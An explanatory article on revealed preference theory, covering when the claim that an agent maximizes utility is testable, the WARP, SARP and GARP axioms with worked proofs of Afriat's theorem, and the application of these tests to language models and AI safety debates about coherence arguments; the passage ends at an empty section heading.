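# Testing whether choices maximize a stable utility function: revealed preference axioms and language models

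## When does the claim that an agent maximizes utility say anything?

Revealed preference analysis infers preferences from choices. An economist records what a person picked and what else was available, then checks whether one fixed ranking of the options could explain every choice. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces the first formal version of the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Economists have since run such tests on shoppers and laboratory volunteers, and researchers now run them on language models.

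By itself, the claim that an agent, human or machine, maximizes utility is consistent with any behaviour. Much of revealed preference theory is about what an analyst must fix in advance for some choices to prove the claim wrong.

### Options, utility and "as if"

A choice set, or menu, is the collection of options open to a chooser on one occasion. A preference ranks one option above another or ranks the two equally. If a chooser's preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive (anyone who prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a quince also prefers the apple to the quince), they form a ranking. A utility function expresses that ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 describe the same chooser. An agent maximizes a utility function if it always chooses an option with the highest number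 on the menu. A function that fits every choice in a record in this way *rationalizes* the record.

When economists say that an agent maximizes utility, they claim only that it behaves *as if* it were maximizing, not that it calculates anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to that field for mathematicians, likewise says that an agent whose preferences over gambles obey four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing *expected* utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

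The "economic man" of the textbooks can attach a pay-off to every outcome, rank the pay-offs and pick the highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, in situations of any complexity. He suggested a much cruder pay-off with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Suppose, for example, that a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or reject each before he sees the next. If the first offer is $16,000, he sells without finding out whether a later buyer would have offered $25,000.

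This is called satisficing. The agent takes the first option that meets a threshold, or the best option seen if none does. The threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, can change. Giarlotta and Petralia describe how a seller may raise the minimum price after a run of near misses and lower it after a run of low bids. Satisficing can take far less effort than examining every option. Simon experimented with two chess positions in which eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he searched only for a clearly winning line. A satisficer and a maximizer follow different procedures, but the difference may not be visible in their choices.

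### A utility function for every policy

The complaint that "maximizes utility" may be empty became prominent in arguments about AI. Some writers had reasoned that an agent exposes itself to sure losses if its choices do not fit expected utility maximization. Optimization will eliminate such losses, they argued, so a sufficiently optimized agent will act as an expected utility maximizer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits this reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and mentions it as one possible justification for modelling advanced AI as a maximizer. For those who also believe that maximizers are dangerous, it seems to follow from mathematics that sufficiently optimized agents will be dangerous.

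Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked that inference in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Call everything that has happened up to some moment, including the agent's own actions, a history *h*. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after each history. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

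An agent collects 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it, so any departure lowers its total. The policy therefore maximizes U, whatever the policy is. Shah applies this argument to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and both count as perfect maximizers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds the example of an "agent" that does nothing.

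U is just the policy written in another notation. We can write it down only if we already know what the agent does, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used nearly the same device constructively, to show that some reward function would produce the behaviour a user intends. They defined H as the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and imagined an agent that is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. The proof works as long as H is not empty, but it doesn't show an engineer how to find H. Leike and colleagues then ask whether a trained model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

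Shah argues that most of the axioms behind the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, concern gambles. In a world without chance, the axioms require only that preferences not run in circles. An observer who sees a single history can always meet that requirement by ranking that history above all others. Richard Ngo reviewed the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and judged Shah broadly correct, though he found the issue more complex than Shah had presented it.

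Shah denied that anyone can infer goals from intelligence alone, but he did not rule out that people are likely to build AI systems with goals. *Math for AI safety* gives reasons to expect such systems: competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers, and reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with an explicit numerical reward. These are claims about how agents come into being, so evidence can count for or against them.

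### One function, several menus

The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some choices when the utility function must stay the same as the menu changes. Suppose somebody is offered an apple, a pear and a quince, and takes the apple. A function that ranks the apple highest explains this, but another function would have explained the pear or the quince equally well. Suppose the quince is then removed and the same person takes the pear. No strict ranking explains both choices, because the first requires the apple to have higher utility than the pear and the second requires the reverse. If the function may change with the menu, it can still explain both choices, but it could have explained any other pair of choices too.

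How much the assumption of a fixed ranking rules out depends on how many menus the analyst has seen. Three fruits can be strictly ranked in six ways. The table counts the possible records, each with one choice per menu, and how many of them match at least one of the six rankings.

| Menus observed | Possible records | Records that a strict ranking explains |
|---|---|---|
| All three fruits | 3 | 3 |
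| The same, plus apple or pear | 6 | 4 |
| The same, plus pear or quince | 12 | 5 |
| The same, plus apple or quince | 24 | 6 |

The claim cannot fail when we observe a choice from only one menu, but it fails for three quarters of the possible records when we observe choices from all four. For purchases at varying prices, where the menus are much larger, Afriat's theorem shows that the claim fails exactly when the purchases violate an axiom called GARP.

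Shah's function fits even a complete description of the policy, which covers every history the agent could meet, because he defines an option as an action after a particular history. Twitching after one history and twitching after another are therefore different options. No option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Testing the claim requires a different kind of counterfactual, about what the agent would have taken if the outcome it took had been missing or if the menu had contained something more.

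In discussion of his essay, Shah later conceded that expected utility maximization is not vacuous once somebody specifies an agent's counterfactual behaviour. He still thought the argument he was attacking failed, because it assumed only that an AI system is intelligent, which gives no information about what the system would choose from other menus. He accepted that people could probably learn a good deal about what any given system would choose. Language models are unusually convenient to study this way, because an experimenter can offer a model the same options in many different combinations.

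### What the analyst has to decide first

Choices from several menus are still not enough to give the claim content. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that strong conclusions about utility maximizers typically need further assumptions, such as constraints on which utility functions are allowed. The claim's content depends mostly on three decisions, and the agent's choices cannot settle any of them.

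Whether choices can contradict each other depends on which options count as the same. If an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are different options, someone choosing fruit can never contradict herself from one day to the next. If the analyst splits options finely enough, none recurs, which is why no choices can refute Shah's function and why redescribing the options can always remove a violation. But grouping options too coarsely can make sensible choices look inconsistent, as when someone carries an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday, and the analyst has left the weather out of the description. Shah grants that the theory becomes more interesting when utility attaches to snapshots of the world at one time rather than to whole histories. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system has preferences of that kind, and he thinks snapshots miss some of what people care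 about.

An analyst also has to decide what the utility function may depend on. In reinforcement learning the reward is often *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on the path that led there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a small example, the task "always go in the same direction". Suppose an agent can go left or right in every state, and a Markov reward makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal. Then both actions are optimal in every state, so an agent that goes left in one state and right in the next earns as much reward as the other two while failing the task. A function of the whole history can assign that agent a lower reward.

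Even under this restriction, an agent with one fixed response to each state maximizes some reward, however pointless its responses are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also shows how to build a Markov reward for any rule that lists the approved actions in each state. The reward is 0 for an approved action and −1 for any other. This is Shah's construction with states in place of histories.

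The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out more behaviour when the utility function may depend only on results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19.

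A third mouse moves left wherever the cheese is. By the same formula it scores 0 for cheese, since the hypothesis that it seeks (or avoids) cheese predicts its movements no better than a coin toss. Yet the same behaviour scores the full 0.69 for a function that assigns 1 to moving left. MacDermott and colleagues can also apply the score to a class of candidate functions when nobody knows which one the system might be optimizing, but a class broad enough to include this function would give the mouse the maximum score.

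Allowing ties can make the claim empty again, because a maximizer may take either of two options with the same utility. If the apple and the pear have equal utility and the quince has no more, the two choices that no strict ranking could explain are consistent with maximization. If every option has the same utility, every possible record of choices is consistent with maximization. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists indifference to everything as one way of being coherent without pursuing goals, though AI Impacts expects few real systems to end up that way.

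Samuelson's version avoids this by requiring a unique best option on every menu. Later economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, allowed the chooser to select several options from a menu, as Giarlotta and Petralia recount. If the data list *all* the options that the chooser considers best, then a chooser who names the apple and leaves out the pear ranks the apple strictly higher. But most experiments record only one pick, so the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. For bundles of goods, the usual assumption is local nonsatiation, which means that near every bundle there is another that the chooser strictly prefers. This rules out a chooser who is indifferent to everything.

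Ties also make satisficing hard to distinguish from maximizing. Suppose a house seller values every satisfactory offer at 1 and every other offer at 0, as in Simon's simple pay-off function. The seller maximizes that function by taking any satisfactory offer.

### Preferring simple utility functions

A separate proposal ranks the candidate functions by complexity. Shah's U is generally as long as the policy it copies, because it has to specify what the agent does after every history. If investigators give more credence to short utility functions than to long ones, "this agent maximizes utility" comes to mean that some *simple* function accounts for its behaviour, which rules out a policy of twitching according to a long random list. Shah similarly says he would expect an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function must be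 relatively simple.

Researchers have made the idea precise in different ways. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used a Solomonoff prior, which gives less weight to candidate functions that take a longer computer program to specify. They calculated the probability that an observed system is an "agent" rather than "just a device". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a fraction of situations. One version of their measure is how much more likely one is to get a given policy by finding a near-optimal solution for a randomly drawn sparse reward function than by drawing a policy at random.

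To test measures of this kind, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial environments, computed an optimal policy for half of them, assigned random policies to the other half, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck in a single state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed got stuck less and tended to reach more of the other states. These results are encouraging for environments this small, with ten states and four actions, where an investigator can compute the optimal policy and check the classifier against it.

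Simplicity is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the language used to measure length, whereas the fruit bowl example gave a plain contradiction. The simplicity criterion also admits one of Shah's own examples, a utility function that assigns 1 to any action whose name begins with A. That function is very short, but the rule "take the action whose name begins with A" is just as short, so talk of utility adds nothing to a plain description of the habit. Attributing a simple goal to an agent is useful only if the goal describes the agent better than a simple rule of conduct does, which is an empirical question about each agent.

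## Which choices can no stable utility function explain?

A shopper chooses from a very large menu called a budget set, which contains every bundle of goods affordable at given prices and income. When prices change, some bundles drop out of the set and others enter it. An analyst who has the prices and the purchases can work out what else the shopper could have bought each time. Economists took almost thirty years to find the exact condition under which one fixed utility function can explain such a record.

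### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. She spends $10 each day, but Tuesday's bundle would have cost $8 on Monday (4 × $1 + 2 × $2), and Monday's bundle would have cost $8 on Tuesday.

So on Monday she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and had $2 left over for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, her choice that day means she ranks 2 apples and 4 pears above 4 apples and 2 pears. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday means she ranks them the other way round, and no single utility function can produce both rankings.

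The shopper bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. If she had instead bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday, she would have spent $8 each day, and the other bundle would have cost $10. Because she would not have spent enough on either day to buy the other bundle, we could not tell which one she preferred, and many utility functions would explain her choices.

In general, let xᵢ be the bundle bought on occasion *i* and pᵢ the list of prices on that occasion. The cost of a bundle x at those prices is pᵢ·x, the sum of each good's price times its quantity. If pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, the shopper could have bought xⱼ for no more than she spent, and xᵢ is *directly revealed preferred* to xⱼ. If xⱼ would have cost strictly less, xᵢ is *strictly* directly revealed preferred to xⱼ.

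Samuelson proposed the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) in 1938. The fruit shopper violates the form of WARP that allows for ties, which requires that if xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ, then xⱼ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

### Contradictions through chains

Samuelson thought that WARP was enough to recover a utility function from a consumer's demand, according to Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*. It isn't, once there are three goods. Consider somebody who buys a single unit of one good on each of three occasions:

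| Occasion | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Price of good 3 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | One unit of good 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | One unit of good 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | One unit of good 3 |

The buyer spends 2 each time. On occasion 1, the buyer chose good 1 when good 2 was cheaper and good 3 was unaffordable. This shows a preference for good 1 over good 2, but doesn't show how the buyer ranks good 1 against good 3. On occasion 2, the buyer chose good 2 and could have afforded good 3 but not good 1. On occasion 3, the buyer chose good 3 and could have afforded good 1 but not good 2. These choices satisfy WARP because, for any two of the goods, only one was affordable when the buyer chose the other. But a utility function would have to rank good 1 above good 2, good 2 above good 3, and good 3 above good 1, which is impossible.

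Hendrik Houthakker dealt with such chains in 1950 with the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that both he and Samuelson assumed an observer who knows the consumer's whole demand function, which gives what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. No real observer knows all this. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, started instead from a finite list of purchases. The paper appeared in a journal in 1967, the date economists usually give for the theorem.

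Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency. Varian (1982) gave it its present name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*. He used it to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximization, without assuming a particular formula for utility or demand.

GARP extends WARP to chains. Call xᵢ *revealed preferred* to xⱼ if a chain of one or more direct revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP requires that if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then xⱼ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xᵢ. The three purchases in the table violate GARP.

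GARP differs from SARP in its treatment of ties. Suppose apples and pears always cost $1 each, and a shopper buys three apples and one pear one day, then one apple and three pears the next. Both bundles cost $4 on both days. Her choices violate SARP, which assumes that every budget set has a single best bundle, but they satisfy GARP, because she may care only about how many pieces of fruit she gets. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that SARP is the right test for a consumer with exactly one best bundle at all prices, and GARP for a consumer who may have several.

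### Afriat's theorem

For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ) for all *i* and *j*.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

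(A function is concave if the average of any two bundles has at least the average of their utilities, and likewise for every other mixture.)

Purchases that maximize a stable utility function satisfy GARP. Afriat showed that the reverse also holds, so any purchases that satisfy GARP could have come from maximizing some utility function. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models for GARP and notes that if a model's choices pass, no other test of the same choices can show that the model failed to maximize utility.

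In the Afriat inequalities in the third statement, Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uᵢ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *i* and λᵢ as the utility of one more dollar on that occasion. The expression in brackets is the extra money the shopper would have needed to buy xⱼ instead of xᵢ, and it is negative if xⱼ was cheaper. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and at an optimum the tangent's slope is proportional to prices. So the utility of xⱼ is at most the utility of xᵢ plus λᵢ times the extra money.

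Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, Afriat could write down a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases *i*, of uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ).

Each purchase contributes one linear formula, and U(x) is the lowest value any of these formulas gives at x. At a chosen bundle xⱼ, the formula for purchase *j* gives uⱼ, because the bracket is zero, and by the Afriat inequalities none of the others gives less. So U(xⱼ) = uⱼ. For any bundle the shopper could have afforded on occasion *j*, the bracket in formula *j* is zero or negative, so that formula gives at most uⱼ, and therefore U is at most uⱼ too. The shopper therefore bought a bundle with the highest utility available. U is also continuous, concave and strictly increasing, because each of the linear formulas is.

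### Why GARP is enough

The other easy part of the theorem is showing that utility maximization implies GARP. Suppose a locally nonsatiated function U rationalizes the purchases. If xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to y, then U(xᵢ) ≥ U(y), since the shopper could have afforded y. If y was strictly cheaper than xᵢ, the shopper could also have afforded any bundle close enough to y. By local nonsatiation, one of those bundles is better than y, so U(xᵢ) > U(y). A cycle that GARP forbids would therefore require a bundle to have higher utility than itself, which is impossible.

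The hard part is deriving the numbers in the Afriat inequalities from GARP. Fostel and colleagues find them one purchase at a time. Let dᵢⱼ be the bracketed term pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ. Under GARP, at least one purchase *n* has no negative dₙⱼ, meaning that no other chosen bundle was strictly cheaper at the prices of purchase *n*. Otherwise, we could step from any purchase to another whose bundle was strictly cheaper at the first purchase's prices, and repeat this indefinitely. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a purchase we had already visited, completing a cycle that GARP forbids.

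If we have found numbers for every purchase except *n*, we can add *n* by choosing uₙ low enough that uₙ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢdᵢₙ for every other purchase *i*, and then choosing λₙ high enough that uⱼ ≤ uₙ + λₙdₙⱼ for every other purchase *j*. This always works if each dₙⱼ is positive. Finding numbers for a single purchase is easy, so we can start with one and add the others in turn to build a list of any length.

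If some dₙⱼ is zero, raising λₙ has no effect on that inequality. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's proof works only when there are no such zeros, and that Erwin Diewert and Varian later gave complete but complicated proofs. Fostel and colleagues offer a short repair. Before solving for the other purchases, they find every bundle xⱼ that would have cost exactly as much as xₙ on occasion *n*, and lower dᵢⱼ to dᵢₙ wherever dᵢₙ is smaller. The altered figures still satisfy GARP, and the numbers that solve the altered inequalities also solve the original ones. They also give a second proof, using the duality theorem of linear programming.

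*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) contains a small example on which we can try the induction. A consumer buys the bundles (4, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1), each at a different set of prices. The table shows the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | **6** (bought) | 6 | 4 |
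| (2, 2) | 10 | **8** (bought) | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | **5** (bought) |

On the third occasion both of the other bundles cost more than the one bought, so that purchase goes last. Of the remaining two, the second goes after the first for the same reason. We start with any numbers we like for the first purchase, say u₁ = 3/4 and λ₁ = 1/8. Then u₂ may be at most 3/4, and we take 1/2. With that choice λ₂ must be at least 1/8, and we take 1/4. The inequalities now limit u₃ to 0 or less, and if we take 0, λ₃ must be at least 1/2. Taking 1/2 gives the same solution that Polisson and Renou reach by another route. With *a* and *b* for the quantities of the two goods, the utility function is the smallest of

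(a + 2b)/8, (a + b − 3)/2 and a + b/2 − 5/2.

The utility function assigns 3/4 to (4, 1), 1/2 to (2, 2) and 0 to (2, 1). On each of the three occasions, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one bought.

The λs are needed because some choices can be explained only if an extra dollar is worth more on one occasion than on another. If we add the Afriat inequalities around any cycle of purchases, the u terms cancel, and the sum of the terms λᵢdᵢⱼ cannot be negative. In the example, (2, 1) would have saved 2 on the second occasion and (2, 2) would have cost 1 extra on the third. Without the λs, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so no solution gives an extra dollar the same value on both occasions. With λ₂ = 1/4 and λ₃ = 1/2, the sum is zero. GARP forbids only cycles in which no term is positive and at least one is negative, which Fostel and colleagues call "obviously negative". In their reading,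 Afriat's theorem is that if there are no obviously negative cycles, we can always choose positive weights that make the sums around all other cycles nonnegative.

### Running the test

To check GARP by brute force one would have to examine every possible cycle, and 50 purchases have more than 10⁶² of them. Varian's method avoids this by finding all the chains at once:

1. Draw a graph with one point for each purchase. Draw an arrow from *i* to *j* if xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ, and mark the arrow as strict if xⱼ was strictly cheaper.
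2. Take each purchase *k* in turn. Wherever there is an arrow from *i* to *k* and another from *k* to *j*, add one from *i* to *j*. When every *k* has had its turn, an arrow connects *i* to *j* exactly when some chain does. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
3. Look for a pair with an arrow of any kind from *i* to *j* and a strict arrow from the first step going from *j* back to *i*. Each such pair is a violation of GARP, and if there are none the purchases satisfy it.

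In the three-good example, the first step produces strict arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The second step adds an arrow from 1 to 3, through 2. In the third step, we find that this new arrow contradicts the strict arrow from 3 to 1. A test of WARP would miss this violation because it skips the second step.

The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so 50 purchases require about 125,000 operations, which is trivial for a computer. *Axiomatic Consistency Tests*, the documentation for the software package prefgraph, treats WARP, SARP and GARP as rules that forbid different kinds of cycles in the same graph of shopping trips. An analyst can also use linear programming instead of the graph to check whether the Afriat inequalities have a solution.

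A GARP test gives only a yes or no, and people who make many choices usually fail it. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets at widely varying prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP exactly. Because such failures are common, researchers normally also report a score for the size of the violations.

### Why the theorem needs local nonsatiation

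A constant utility function is consistent with any record of choices, including the fruit shopper's contradictory purchases. Local nonsatiation excludes that function. The proof uses this assumption at one point, where the shopper could have bought a strictly cheaper bundle, to conclude that the chosen bundle was strictly better. Without it, we could conclude only that the chosen bundle was at least as good, and a cycle of such comparisons would mean that all the bundles in it are equally good.

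The assumption also affects how the analyst records the data. A locally nonsatiated consumer spends all the money she can, so the analyst can use the cost of her purchase as her income. If someone wants only three apples and keeps her change, this method would leave out bundles she could have afforded.

The assumption that a chooser would always like a little more of something can fail when goods come only in whole units, even though it seems safe for ordinary shopping or money payoffs. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example. At prices (3, 2) a consumer buys one unit of good 1, and at prices (2, 3) she buys one unit of good 2. Each time she pays 3 when the other good would have cost 2, so she violates GARP. Yet she may be maximizing a utility function, the total number of units. With 3 to spend, she can afford only one unit at either set of prices, and she doesn't care which good it is.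 Saving 1 by buying the cheaper good would be worth nothing to her because she couldn't buy anything with it.

Matthew Polisson and John Quah proved in 2013 that maximization again implies GARP if the consumer can also spend leftover money on a good available in any quantity, even if the analyst never observes those purchases. She would then have taken the cheaper unit and spent the difference on that good. A satisficer can violate GARP for similar reasons, because she has no interest in improving on a bundle that is good enough.

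### What a pass leaves open

If any locally nonsatiated utility function explains a finite list of purchases from ordinary budget sets, so does a concave one. No such list can therefore show that a shopper's utility is not concave. For example, suppose a and b are the quantities of two goods. A shopper who dislikes variety and maximizes a² + b², which is not concave, can make the same purchases at any prices as one who maximizes a + b, which is concave, because both can spend everything on whichever good is cheaper. Samuelson noted in 1950 that a consumer in a competitive market never buys a bundle at which her indifference curve bows away from the origin. He described such points as "shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase Polisson and Renou later used in a paper's title.

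Menus of other shapes can reveal some differences between the two shoppers. If they must choose between (5, 5) and (9, 0), the first takes (9, 0), since 81 is more than 50, and the second takes (5, 5), since 10 is more than 9. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that when budget sets do not have straight edges, purchases can refute quasi-concavity, a weaker condition than concavity that concerns only the shape of the indifference curves.

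According to Polisson and Renou, the result holds because only the order of the utilities matters. An analyst can choose the gaps between them, and they show that the analyst can always make the gaps shrink fast enough, as utility rises, for a concave function to fit. In the example above the utilities went from 0 to 1/2 to 3/4. Under expected utility the analyst can't choose the gaps freely, because their size affects which gambles the agent accepts. So choices among gambles can show that an expected utility maximizer's function isn't concave.

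Smoothness is testable even on ordinary budget sets. A shopper who buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1) satisfies GARP. But her indifference curve must have a kink at (3, 3), because it touches two budget lines of different slopes there.

Passing GARP means that a stable ranking could explain the choices, but it often leaves many possible rankings. In Polisson and Renou's example, the consumer bought (4, 1) when (2, 2) would have cost the same. She may prefer (4, 1) or rank the two equally, since the Afriat inequalities still hold if both utilities are set to 1/2 and the other numbers are unchanged. In the extreme case, no chosen bundle was affordable when the shopper bought any of the others. Fostel and colleagues show that we can then find a utility function that ranks the chosen bundles in any order, and they caution against reading much into the function that the proof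 constructs.

GARP does not require *expected* utility either. Dembo and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Each of three assets pays out in a different state. An investor knows that state 2 has probability 1/3, but knows only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up to 2/3. Suppose she buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). She spends 11 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 13, so the two purchases cannot violate GARP.

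But on the first occasion she could have swapped the amounts for states 1 and 2 and paid only 10. Not swapping makes sense only if she considers state 1 less likely than state 2, which means that state 1 has a probability below 1/3. By the same argument, her second purchase implies that state 3 also has a probability below 1/3, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. Her choices therefore fit some utility function over bundles, but not expected utility with a single set of probabilities. None of the 154 people in the experiment made choices exactly consistent with expected utility on the natural assumption that all three states are equally likely.

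### With two goods, WARP is enough

The chain of contradictions in the earlier example needed three goods. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that with only two goods, any record that violates SARP also violates WARP, using the versions of both axioms that don't allow ties. Banerjee and Murphy extended this in 2006 to the versions that allow ties, so with two goods the same records violate WARP and GARP.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, found the general condition on budgets behind Rose's result. The condition uses each occasion's list of prices divided by the amount spent, so that every budget is 1. Checking longer chains of choices rules out nothing that WARP allows if, among any three of these lists, one has prices that are all at or below, or all at or above, some weighted average of the other two.

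To see why, suppose that three purchases form a cycle, with x₁ directly revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and x₃ to x₁, and that the prices on occasion 1 are at or below an average of those on occasions 2 and 3. The shopper could afford x₃ on occasion 3, when she bought it, and on occasion 2, because x₂ is directly revealed preferred to x₃. She could therefore have afforded x₃ at the average prices, and also at the prices on occasion 1, which are no higher. So x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₃. But x₃ is also directly revealed preferred to x₁, so these two purchases alone produce a contradiction. A similar argument covers the remaining cases.

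With two goods, the condition always holds. If we plot the three price lists as points in a plane, the one whose first price is in the middle must lie on, directly above or directly below the line that joins the other two. In the three-good example the condition fails, because on each occasion one good is more expensive than on both other occasions and another is cheaper than on both.

Experiments with two-good budgets therefore cannot separately test whether preferences are transitive. Subjects can still fail, but every failure includes at least one pair of choices that contradict each other. The condition of Cherchye and colleagues involves only prices and incomes, so an experimenter can check it before anyone makes a choice.

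### Choices from short menus

Many experiments offer a few separate options instead of a budget set, so there are no prices to show that an unchosen option was cheaper. Wakker (1989) credits Kenneth Arrow, in 1959, and Marcel Richter, in 1966, with conditions that are necessary and sufficient for choices from arbitrary options to come from a single ranking that allows ties. Both conditions allow the chooser to name several options as equally best.

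Arrow's condition compares a menu with a smaller menu made from part of it. If any of the best options on the large menu are still available on the small one, then those, and no others, must be best on the small one. Amartya Sen later divided this into two requirements:

- *Contraction*: an option that is best on a menu remains best when other options are removed. The tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class.
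- *Expansion*: if two options are both best on a menu, then when other options are added, either both remain best or neither does. If two pupils tie for the tallest in a class and one of them is the tallest in the school, so is the other.

The person who took the apple from the full fruit bowl, but the pear once the quince was gone, violates contraction. Someone who is equally happy with the apple or the pear, but chooses only the apple once a quince is added, violates expansion. If the observed choices satisfy both requirements and cover at least every menu of two or three options, a single ranking explains them all.

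Sen also studied a milder expansion condition, under which an option that is best on each of two menus must be best on the two combined. Together with contraction, it guarantees only that comparisons between pairs explain the choices, and those comparisons need not be fully transitive. For example, a tea drinker who likes sugar may be unable to taste a difference of one grain but able to taste a difference of two. She is indifferent between cups with one and two grains, and between cups with two and three, but prefers three grains to one. Offered all three cups, she accepts either the two-grain or the three-grain cup. Her choices satisfy contraction and the milder condition but violate Sen's stricter one, because the one-grain and two-grain cups are equally acceptable as a pair, but only the two-grain cup remains acceptable when the three-grain cup is added. Suzumura (2006), in *Rational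 Choice and Revealed Preference*, devotes a chapter to rationalizing choices without full transitivity.

In practice, an analyst rarely sees a choice from every menu. Someone might choose only between pairs of fruit, taking the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince, and the quince over the apple. No ranking explains these choices, yet they cannot violate contraction or expansion because none of the three menus contains another. If the person had also chosen from all three fruits, any choice would have violated one of those two conditions.

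Richter's congruence axiom works for any collection of menus. One option is revealed preferred to another if the chooser named it as best when the other was on the menu, and the preference is *strict* if the chooser did not also name the other. The axiom forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. Dziewulski and colleagues state it in this form, which is GARP with "on the menu" in place of "affordable" and "not named as best" in place of "strictly cheaper".

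The replacement for "strictly cheaper" requires a complete list of the best options in each menu. If the experimenter records only one pick from each menu, the analyst must again assume there are no ties. An alternative is to use options whose order is already known. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) does this in extending Afriat's theorem to lotteries, payments at different dates and other kinds of choice. It requires the utility function to increase along some known ordering, such as more money over less, and that ordering supplies the strict comparisons that prices supply in a shop.

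For example, suppose a person picks a mug over a pen with a dollar attached, and later picks the same pen, without the dollar, over the same mug. The first pick implies that the mug is at least as good as the pen with the dollar, and therefore strictly better than the pen alone. The second pick contradicts this, because it implies that the pen alone is at least as good as the mug. Indifference between the mug and the pen cannot explain both picks, because someone who was indifferent would have taken the pen with the dollar in the first choice.

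## How is the size of a violation measured?

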